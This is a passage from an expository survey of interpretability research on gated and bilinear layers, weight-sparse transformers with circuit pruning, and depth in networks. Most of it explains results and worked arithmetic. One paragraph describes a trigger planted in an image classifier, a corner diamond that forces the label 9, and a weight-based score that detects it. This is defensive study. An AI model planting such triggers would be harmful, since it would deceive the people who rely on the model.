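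The earlier paper also argued that a two-sigmoid unit allows an edit that acts only when two conditions hold, which no single ordinary unit can express. The later experiments weaken this claim. Oskin installed the rule "promote B after A if C appeared in the previous 48 tokens", using an attention head to carry information about C. The edit passed in 31 of 90 attempts with two-sigmoid units and in 28 of 90 with ordinary GELU units, where a single unit added the two signals and subtracted a threshold. When the condition held, B typically ranked first in the GELU model and 110th in the two-sigmoid model.

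## Gated and bilinear layers

The feed-forward units of most current language models multiply two sums of the same inputs, as Oskin's two-sigmoid units do. Designers adopted this multiplication because it made the models more accurate. It also changes what a single unit can compute and where a reader has to look for an explanation.

### One sum multiplied by another

A layer of *gated linear units* (GLUs) has three tables of weights, W, V and P:

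GLU(x) = P[(Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)]

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, so each unit multiplies its sum from W by a *gate*, which is its sum from V after the activation function σ. In SwiGLU, the most common version, σ is Swish. A *bilinear layer* leaves out σ:

Bilinear(x) = P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]

Suppose a unit's first sum is 3. If its second sum is 4, a SwiGLU unit with α = 1 outputs 11.8 and a bilinear unit outputs 12. If the second sum is −4, the SwiGLU unit outputs −0.2, because the gate is almost closed, but the bilinear unit outputs −12.

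Multiplication lets one unit do what would otherwise take several. A single bilinear unit computes XOR as (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Another computes the product x₁x₂, which took six curves in Liu and colleagues' Kolmogorov–Arnold network.

Setting every first sum to 1 lets a gated layer with biases represent everything that an ordinary layer with the same number of units and the same σ can. But the third table takes up parameters, so a gated layer with the same number of parameters has only about two thirds as many units. Bilinear layers are harder to rank because they can compute some functions exactly that ReLU layers can only approximate, such as the product of two inputs, but the reverse is also true. Two ReLU units compute |x| exactly, while a single bilinear layer of any width computes only quadratic functions, and every quadratic function differs from |x| by at least 0.125 somewhere between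 −1 and 1.

It is unclear why gating helps language models. Noam Shazeer, who introduced SwiGLU in 2020, attributed its success to "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, offers an explanation based on networks with one input. An ordinary ReLU layer approximates a curve by joining straight pieces. With a ReLU gate, each active unit multiplies two linear functions of the input, so the layer joins pieces of parabolas, which fit a smooth curve better. Doubling the number of parameters divides the error by about four in the ordinary layer and by about eight in the gated one. Queiruga estimates that 15 gated units (76 parameters) can match 50 ordinary ones (151 parameters).

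The advantage was smaller on real data. On a dataset about aircraft wings, Queiruga's measured rates imply that doubling the parameters reduces the error by 24 percent with gating and 16 percent without it. On California house prices, the reduction is about 6 percent with or without gating. Queiruga cautions that the effect may not dominate in large models, because the functions they are trained to approximate may not be smooth enough.

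### Less readable units, orderly directions

In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) examined how gating affects individual units. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. The ordinary feed-forward layer had 512 units and the gated one had 340, so each had about 131,000 parameters.

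Smithline and Mascioli's statement that all their designs reached about 100 percent accuracy on the test is true only of successful runs. The ordinary network solved the task in three of five runs, and in 12 of 20 runs in a larger set. The gated network averaged 99.4 percent over five runs with GELU in the gate, but with SiLU one run in five failed.

Numbers modulo 113 lie on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and earlier research found that networks solve this task with waves that repeat around the circle. A wave of the sum can be built from waves of the two numbers:

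cos(k(a + b)) = cos(ka) cos(kb) − sin(ka) sin(kb)

where k sets the wave's frequency. *Fourier concentration* measures how closely a unit follows a single wave. It treats the unit's activation as a function of the sum, splits that function into waves of different frequencies, and takes the share of the total power that belongs to the strongest. A unit that follows one wave scores 1, and a unit that follows two equally scores 0.5.

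Smithline and Mascioli also applied the measure to directions, which are weighted combinations of all the units in a layer. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.

| | Ordinary | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of single units | 0.34 ± 0.13 | 0.17 ± 0.12 |
| Concentration of the top direction | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Average of the top six directions | 0.36 | 0.46 |
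| Variation covered by ten directions | 85.8% | 100.0% |

The ± figures are standard deviations across five runs. They are large enough that the difference between 0.34 and 0.17 is only about twice its standard error. Much of the ordinary network's spread comes from one run that scored 0.09, while the other four average about 0.40.

Measurements from one gated network support the finding. Its two sums scored 0.36 and 0.37 separately, but their product scored 0.22, so the multiplication itself lowers the concentration. Multiplying waves can have this effect. For example, the product of a wave with 5 cycles and one with 8 is an equal mixture of waves with 3 and 13 cycles, so two factors that each score 1 have a product that scores 0.5.

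The computation is still orderly. Ten directions cover practically all the variation among the 340 gated units, and the top directions follow waves at least as closely as those of the ordinary network. Whether gating makes the network harder to read therefore depends on the *unit of analysis*, the parts into which the reader divides the network. A reader who examined the units one at a time would conclude that it does, but could conclude the opposite after examining the main directions.

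Smithline and Mascioli found similar structure in the gated layer's weights, with an average concentration of 0.38. This figure is approximate because the calculation ignores the gate's nonlinearity. They compare it with a single-unit value of 0.07, but their main comparison uses 0.17, and they don't explain the difference.

The task matters too. When the networks had to count how often each symbol appeared in a list, 93 percent of gated units were strongly selective for particular symbols, compared with 33 percent of ordinary ones. For gated units, this measure uses only one of the two sums, before the multiplication.

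The paper's main result concerns the *mixture of experts*, a different design in which a router sends each token to one of several small feed-forward layers. Smithline and Mascioli trained networks to add 7 to a three-digit number and then switched off the whole feed-forward part. Accuracy fell to 12 percent in the ordinary network and 10 percent in the gated one, but only to 44 percent in the network with four experts, because its attention block had learned to do more of the computation. The result was similar, at 49 percent, when the routing was random and untrained. Changing one component can therefore move part of the computation into another, so part of the explanation has to be found there too.

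### Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

A bilinear layer can be analyzed exactly from its weights alone, whereas principal component analysis needs activations, so its directions depend on the inputs researchers choose. Lee Sharkey proposed using bilinear layers for interpretability in 2023, and *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to interpret them.

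The method is easiest to follow with one unit and two inputs:

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ − x₂² = x₁² − x₂²

The four products in the middle fit into a table, or matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | −1 |
| x₂ | 1 | −1 |

Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, averaging the two off-diagonal entries leaves the output unchanged. Both become 0, and the matrix is now symmetric:

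| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | −1 |

An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its *eigenvalue* is the factor by which it does so. Here the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Every symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If they have length 1, then

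output = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

where the e's are the eigenvectors, the λ's are their eigenvalues, and e · x measures how far the input points along e. For the input (3, 2), this gives 9 − 4 = 5, the same as (3 + 2)(3 − 2).

The eigenvectors show that the two inputs contribute separately, although the unit's weights suggest that they interact. Two units that compute x₁ × x₁ and −x₂ × x₂ would have the same combined matrix, so the eigenvectors describe the function regardless of which units compute it.

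In a larger layer, each output is a weighted sum of many units and can again be described by one symmetric matrix. The output resembles an additive model in which every curve is a parabola, except that its inputs are projections onto directions rather than named measurements. If only a few eigenvalues are large, the explanation can be short.

Eigenvectors don't always give the simplest description. Writing the product x₁x₂ in terms of its eigenvectors gives ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², the identity used in the example of Kolmogorov's theorem, but most people would find x₁x₂ easier to understand.

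### Digits and negations

Pearce and colleagues first applied the method to image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. In the classifier for handwritten digits, each digit has its own matrix, whose eigenvectors can be displayed as images. The top two eigenvectors for the digit 5 detect its horizontal upper stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), reported that keeping 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by less than one percent.

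The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. But they were clean only when the model was trained on images with added random noise. Without noise, they were concentrated on stray pixels near the edges, which showed that the model had overfitted. Pearce and colleagues used these pixels to construct patterns that made the model misclassify digits, so the eigenvectors had identified pixels that affected its behaviour.

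The researchers also tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer. A classifier had learned to detect whether an image resembled either a secret picture of a 1 or its negative. When they trained a bilinear network on the same task, one eigenvector dominated, and it showed the secret picture. They had to train a new network because the method doesn't work on the puzzle's original one.

An eigenvector can still be polysemantic. Its contribution depends on the square of the input's projection onto it, so an input and its negative have the same effect. In the earlier paper, the positive and negative parts of one eigenvector for the digit 1 represented 1s with different slants. Another eigenvector for 1 responded most strongly to images of 4s, but an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue probably cancelled out that response, so interpreting the first alone would be misleading.

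Interpreting language models takes an extra step, because the outputs of their inner layers have no obvious meaning. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One feature promotes words such as "good" after a negation. Its matrix showed that it requires both a negation such as "not" and a context that would otherwise favour negative words. This combination is a product, and its matrix, like that of x₁x₂, has one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue, 0.62 and −0.66.

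Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but they also examined many features in three language models of up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors predicted the activation with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for just over half of the variation, so two eigenvectors can leave much of it unexplained. The layer's matrix comes entirely from the weights, but interpreting it requires features that the autoencoder learns from data, so the result also depends on the autoencoder. Training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's own error hardly changed.

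### What the missing curve costs

Bilinear layers do slightly worse than SwiGLU in most comparisons. Pearce and colleagues trained both types on children's stories. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) compared them on stories and on pictures of clothing.

| Comparison | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce: loss, same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.321 |
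| Pearce: loss, same training time | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| Abohwo and Mosen: loss on stories | 1.907 | 1.904 |
| Abohwo and Mosen: accuracy on clothing | 84.6% | 86.8% |

In Pearce and colleagues' test, SwiGLU needed 6 percent less data to reach the bilinear model's final loss, but SwiGLU took longer to process each batch. The bilinear model's lower data efficiency therefore matters mainly when data is scarce.

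In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) found bilinear and SwiGLU layers "basically the same" in language models of about 500 million parameters. Bilinear designs did much worse at the size of GPT-2 small, but Riggs suspects that the training settings favoured standard models of that size. The two results therefore don't establish that bilinear layers improve with scale.

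Abohwo and Mosen tried to keep the eigenvectors without the loss of accuracy by making the gate mildly nonlinear. Accuracy on clothing rose to 86.2 percent, and the most important eigenvectors stayed close to those of a bilinear layer. But if the gate is at all nonlinear, the eigenvectors describe the layer only approximately.

Deployed models mostly use nonlinear gates, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) concludes that getting bilinear layers requires training from scratch. Converting a trained model may be an alternative. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually reduced Swish's α to 0, which makes Swish linear and the layer bilinear. After 400 million tokens of further training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept the nonlinear gate, and the gap was still shrinking. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable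 manifolds* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and instead uses bilinear layers in a separate network that breaks the model's representations into polynomial parts.

### Stacked bilinear layers

The exact description by eigenvectors applies to one layer. A second bilinear layer multiplies quadratic functions, which gives polynomials of degree up to 4. A third layer raises the maximum degree to 8, and L layers raise it to 2ᴸ. With biases and ten inputs, the polynomial for one output can have 66 terms after one layer, 1,001 after two and 43,758 after three.

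The contributions also stop being separate. If the next layer squares the output of the worked example, the result is

(x₁² − x₂²)² = x₁⁴ − 2x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴

and the effect of x₁ now depends on x₂. A symmetric matrix can't hold a polynomial of degree 4, so there is no longer a single set of eigenvectors that removes all such interactions.

Pearce and colleagues instead worked backwards one layer at a time. They found the eigenvectors of the last layer, then treated each as an output of the layer before. With 300 dimensions, this gives 300 eigenvectors per output for one layer, 90,000 for two and 27 million for three. They interpreted a two-layer digit classifier this way but do not expect the method to scale to large models.

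In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer bilinear network to recognise house numbers in photographs. They analysed its layers together, using an algorithm that ranks the directions inside the network by their importance to the whole network. Removing about 70 percent of the directions did not reduce the network's accuracy of about 85 percent, and the remaining directions yielded recognisable digits. Networks with one to four bilinear layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than comparable ReLU networks.

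This network was readable partly because it used little of its expressive power. In the first two layers, about 90 percent of the weight, by the paper's measure, was on products of an input and a constant, which are not really interactions. The network could have computed a complicated polynomial of degree 8, but it did most of its multiplication in the last layer. Dooms and colleagues warn that deeper models may contain interactions that span several layers and are harder to interpret.

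A computer can compare the polynomials of two networks without writing them out, even when nobody can read them in full. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) does this one layer at a time. Its similarity score is 1 only if the two networks compute the same function up to a positive scale factor, regardless of how the computation is split among their units.

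One test of the score used a one-layer network trained to label any house number with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. The network did so 96 percent of the time, while its accuracy on normal images stayed at 81 percent. A score comparing outputs on normal images separated the versions of the network from before and after this training by only 0.09. The weight-based score separated them by 0.24, or by 0.43 for the part of the network that recognises 9s, and it required no knowledge of the diamond.

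Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also used the score to follow the training of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention and no feed-forward layers, and found distinct stages that were less clear with other measures. They acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting that a network has changed than at identifying which components are responsible.

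## Wider transformers with most weights set to zero

Designers can also add more units instead of changing what each one computes, as gating does, so that each might encode fewer features. A common explanation for polysemantic units is that the model has too few units. For example, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write in *Unboxing the Black Box* that one unit encodes several features because a model has a limited number of units. If that were the whole explanation, widening a layer should make its units easier to interpret.

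### Whether extra width separates features

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and others studied the effect of limited width by training small networks to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. As Shi and colleagues describe, the trained networks gave some features their own dimension, made others share dimensions, and dropped the rest, depending on how rare and how important the features were.

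Features can share a unit with little error when they are rare. Suppose two features each occur in 5 percent of inputs, independently and always at strength 1, and the layer has a single unit. Storing only the first feature, and always guessing 0 for the second, gives an average squared error of 0.05. The unit can instead store the first minus the second, so that a positive value means the first feature and a negative value means the second. This fails only when both features occur, so the average squared error falls to 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. Adding a second unit would reduce the error by only that 0.005.

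Extra width does reduce the overlap that features are forced to have. For d features whose directions have length 1, in a layer of m units, the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least

d(d − m)/m

counting each pair twice. For 1,000 features, this minimum is 9,000 at a width of 100, 1,000 at a width of 500, and zero at a width of 1,000. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* likewise found that small networks with more units per layer had more units that represented a single feature, at a higher computing cost.

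The width needed to read features back depends mostly on how many are present at once. Suppose each feature has a fixed weighted sum of the layer's values that must recover it to within a set error whenever at most k of the d possible features are present. According to Shi and colleagues, a width proportional to k² log d is enough, and no scheme can do much better over a broad range of cases. Doubling the number of simultaneous features from 5 to 10 therefore roughly quadruples the width, while increasing the number of possible features from a million to a trillion only doubles it. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the layer's values can work with a width proportional to k log(d/k), but a network may be unable to do this search between layers.

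Language models offer some indirect evidence that width reduces interference. If feature directions spread out evenly in a representation of width m, their average squared overlap is 1/m, and in some toy models the loss falls at the same rate. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis led by Yizhou Liu, which found that the loss of open language models falls roughly as 1/m^0.91. That analysis measured overlap only in the last step, which turns a representation into token scores, so it doesn't show how much features overlap in earlier layers.

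A network wide enough to give every feature its own unit may still have units that are hard to interpret. Lecomte and others (2024) found that random starting weights can put two features on the same unit even when there are at least as many units as features. Noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there.

### Training with few connections

One way to encourage separation is to limit the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most weights held at zero. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

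A typical model had eight layers and represented each token by 2,048 numbers. The limit on nonzero weights also covered biases and token embeddings, and a milder rule set three quarters of the values at each point in the computation to zero. The only dense component was a table that scores each possible next token from the latest token alone. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow one another.

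SoLU discourages units from being active at the same time, whereas this method limits how many inputs and outputs each unit has. A unit with few connections can't collect one concept from hundreds of inputs or spread it over hundreds of outputs.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to choose between ".add" and "+=" by remembering whether a variable is a set or a string.

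To find the circuit for a task, they pruned the model's *nodes*. A node is a single unit, one of the numbers inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of a token's representation. They used an algorithm to search for the smallest set of nodes that can do the task when every other node is fixed at its average value over the training data. The target was usually a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. Their main measure of readability was the average number of edges left per task, where an *edge* is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes.

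By this measure, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits contain parts that are necessary for the task.

### How one model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and these are enough to do the task almost perfectly. It works in two steps. First, two units in the earliest feed-forward layer respond to the token that opens the string, which is a bracket followed by a quotation mark:

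| Opening token | "Quote detector" unit | "Quote type" unit |
|---|---|---|
| (" | positive | positive |
| (' | positive | negative |

An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, then collects *values*, mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. One head in a much later layer uses the detector as its key and the type unit as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so the key from an opening quotation mark always matches best, and the head copies that mark's type.

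Suppose the opening token gets a match score of 5 and nine other tokens get 0. Attention divides its weight in proportion to e⁵ and e⁰, so the opening token receives 148/(148 + 9), or 94 percent. If the type unit's value is 1 for a double quotation mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for the other tokens, the head's weighted sum is 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

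The explanation is very nearly complete for this task, but less complete for everything else these parts do. The two units and the head's key and value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Only some of the nodes respond to a single thing throughout the training data. Treating the query as constant is also a simplification, because across all the training data, replacing the query with a constant does about 18 percent as much harm as removing it.

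Gao and colleagues tested predictions based on a second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects a list within a list when the average is high enough. The same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list also made it close the list with two brackets, as the explanation predicted. Dense models of similar ability also mistook long nested lists for flat ones.

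Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to study closely because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The six components in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

### Fewer weights or more units

There are two ways to make such a model sparser. Allowing fewer nonzero weights at the same model size makes the circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and also lowers the loss.

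The first result is the usual trade-off, since a model with fewer nonzero weights can represent fewer functions. The second is an exception, because the wider model is more expressive even though each unit has fewer connections on average. With the same number of nonzero weights, it can represent everything the narrower model can by leaving the extra units unconnected. If 8,000 incoming weights are spread over 1,000 units, each unit has an average of eight, and with 4,000 units the average falls to two.

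The extra expressive power comes from having more places to put the weights. Gao and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly L₀ log N bits to say which weights are nonzero, where L₀ is their number and N is the total number of weights, zero or not. An exact count for a million nonzero weights gives these figures:

| Total weights | Bits to say which are nonzero |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.7 million |
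| 100 million | 8.1 million |
| 1 billion | 11.4 million |

The values of the nonzero weights, at 16 bits each, take another 16 million bits in every row. Describing the whole network therefore takes about a third more bits in the last row than in the first. In Gauderis and colleagues' formula, this growth is in the wiring diagram, which gets longer even as explanations of individual behaviours get shorter. Understanding how the model closes strings, for example, requires only a few of the connections.

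A second measure of readability supports the benefit of width but not of fewer nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues restricted each node's activation to two values, on or off, and checked how much the task loss rose. If it hardly rises, an explanation can ignore how strongly a node is active. The results were noisy, but the loss generally rose less in wider models with the same number of nonzero weights. Among models of the same size, it generally rose less in those with more nonzero weights, although their circuits were larger. Having fewer nonzero weights may therefore force each node to carry more information in how strongly it is active. For example, the node that tracks list depth has three meaningful levels of activation.

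Training for longer was no way around the trade-off either. It lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

### The same weights over more units

A simpler experiment helps to show why spreading weights out can improve accuracy. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained a network with eight hidden units to recognise whether any of eight groups of four inputs was entirely true:

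(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈) or …

They then split each unit into two and divided its input weights between the halves. Copying the output weights to both halves added a few weights, so they removed the smallest weights to restore the original count and continued training. For comparison, they also trained the original network further.

The original network reached 78.7 percent accuracy. The network with 16 units reached 99.4 percent when the split kept each group's inputs together, and 88.7 percent when the split was random. The original network had clear weight patterns for only four of the eight groups, while the network that kept groups together had them for all eight.

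A random split helps because it rarely puts two whole groups in the same half. If each of their eight inputs goes to a random half, the chance that all eight land together is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. But the four inputs of a single group stay together only 1 time in 8, and a unit needs all four to recognise the group. This probably explains much of the gap between random and informed splits in a network this small.

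Kong and colleagues also tried the method on image classifiers, where the true features are unknown. Accuracy rose, with the largest relative gains in the narrowest networks. On one set of photographs, a network with each of its 32 units split into four matched the accuracy of an ordinary network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. Grouping inputs by an estimate of which ones belong together did no better than splitting them at random. A control network with the same number of units and weights, but overlapping inputs, generally did worse, so the number of units does not fully account for the gain.

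The gains shrank as the original networks got wider, unless the number of classes grew too. This fits the idea that the method relieves crowding. The evidence that units became simpler is that their weights overlapped less, but Kong and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the units. Their experiments did not include transformers, but the results agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that more units can improve accuracy without more nonzero weights.

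### What pruning can get wrong

A small circuit is a good explanation only if the full model works the same way. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

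Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. The original task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she", which required a circuit of about 10 nodes. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95 percent of the time, using about 30 nodes. The larger size is some reassurance, but if pruning can find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, it can also find the wrong circuit for a real behaviour.

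This happened on a task where the model completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person named. Drori pruned with sentences that named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model cannot have relied on that shortcut, because it was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

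Individual nodes can change their meaning too. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one. A reply to Drori's post suggests that such changes can happen in general because, with so many nodes to remove, the search can pick ones whose effects cancel in just the way that produces the right answer.

Drori's criticism is of the pruning, not of sparse training itself. It also doesn't apply exactly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values. That made the circuits smaller and possibly less faithful. With averages, the circuit for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits also fall short of a stricter test, in which a removed node could take any value it has in normal use. It is an open question whether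 sparse models keep their 16-fold advantage under a more faithful pruning method. The predictions about nested lists are stronger evidence of understanding than circuit size is, because the researchers confirmed them on the full model.

### Explaining single weights

Another test avoids choosing a task in advance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule can say when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules to describe those places. They then removed the weight everywhere except where a rule applied, and calculated

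recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

If the loss is 3.0000 for the intact model, 3.0004 without the weight, and 3.0001 with the weight restored only where the rule applies, the rule recovers 75 percent of the weight's effect. To pass, a rule has to recover at least 75 percent and apply to no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight everywhere else has to recover at most 25 percent. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule "the token is *import* or *from*" recovered 100 percent, and restoring the weight on all other tokens recovered nothing.

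The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules did reliably well across ten more samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

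The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture. The sparse one has about six times the dense one's share of reliably explained weights. The first column alone would have made the dense models look much more readable than they are. The choice of language model changed the shares by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change how the models ranked.

Most nonzero weights failed, even in the sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have explanations, but this counts the zeros, which make up 98 or 99 percent of the total and do nothing. Among the nonzero weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed. The method may miss some weights that have simple explanations, because its rules are mostly based on one token and its neighbours. The rules rarely capture meaning and can't track whether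 the text is inside an open string.

The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. They can still reveal more than a single label for the whole unit. For example, one unit in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers. It has only nine nonzero input weights, and separate rules describe when each matters, including rules for numbers with one, two and three digits. Each unit in a dense model of the same width would have about 2,000 input weights.

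### Cost and existing models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits that could handle scattered weights are about 16 times slower than the ones that work on blocks. As of November 2025, Gao and colleagues had not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the models readable. They think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

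They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one, training the two together with *bridges* that translate between their representations at each layer. They edited the sparse model's node for quotation-mark type as if the string had opened with a single mark. When translated through a bridge, this edit sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. A similar edit to a node that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used the same four-layer dense model.

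Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model. They take a table of weights W from a finished dense model and look for two tables, A and B, that are mostly zeros and satisfy

W ≈ AB

The method inserts a row of new units into the middle of what was a single step. Each new unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. On standard circuit-finding tasks, the method needed fewer connections than rival replacements that were equally close to the original model, and it used less than 1 percent of the data the rivals needed for training.

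Yan and colleagues applied the method to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, far larger than sparse training can handle, but replaced only one table of weights there. In GPT-2 small they replaced all 48 tables in the attention and feed-forward layers, and had to train the nonzero weights further to keep the errors from building up.

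## Deeper networks

Extra depth, unlike extra width, adds steps that each work on the result of the previous one. A few steps can compute a function that a single layer would need a very large number of units to compute, and sometimes the steps themselves are a good explanation of the function.

### Folding a line ten times

The standard example is the *tent map*, which takes two ReLU units:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

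for x between 0 and 1. Its graph rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0. For example, T(0.3) = 0.6 and T(0.6) = 0.8.

Applying T to its own output gives two peaks. The outer T draws a complete tent while the inner one rises from 0 to 1, and another while it falls. Each further repetition doubles the number of straight pieces:

| Repetitions | Units | Straight pieces | Fewest units in one hidden layer |
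|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | at least 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | at least 1,023 |

The last column follows because a single hidden layer only adds its units together, and each ReLU unit contributes one bend. More generally, Telgarsky (2015) points out in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* that adding two functions with a and b pieces gives at most a + b pieces, but feeding one into the other can give a × b.

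Allowing approximation doesn't help the shallow network much. Take 1,024 evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. Applying T ten times labels them all correctly. By Telgarsky's counting argument, a function with p pieces mislabels at least (1,024 − 4p)/3,072 of the points. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 pieces, so it mislabels at least 20 percent.

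Telgarsky's later version of the theorem compares networks that are both deep. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states it, for large enough L, a network with on the order of L² layers and L² units can compute a function that no network with L layers and up to 2^L units can approximate well. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) proves an exponential gap between two layers and three, using functions that have many inputs and oscillate less.

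These are specially constructed functions, and it is hard to prove that ordinary ones need much depth. According to *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021), a proof that networks of reasonable size need more than six layers for some well-behaved function would also establish limits on logical circuits that standard techniques probably can't prove.

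### When the steps are the explanation

"Apply T ten times" is a complete explanation of the 20-unit network. Increasing the repetitions from ten to a hundred changes one number in that explanation, but raises the number of pieces from 1,024 to about 10³⁰. Telgarsky notes that a network that loops through the same layers needs the same number of parameters however many times it repeats them. Depth therefore adds expressive power here with almost no increase in the complexity of the explanation.

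However, the shallow network is easier to explain than you might expect from its 1,023 or more units, because they can also follow a pattern, with a bend every 1/1,024 and a slope that alternates between 1,024 and −1,024. Someone who noticed this could describe either network as a zigzag with 512 equal teeth.

As with the sine classifier, someone who knows the rule still has to compute each output. Ten steps take an input of 0.3 to 0.8, but take the nearby input 0.301 to 0.224.

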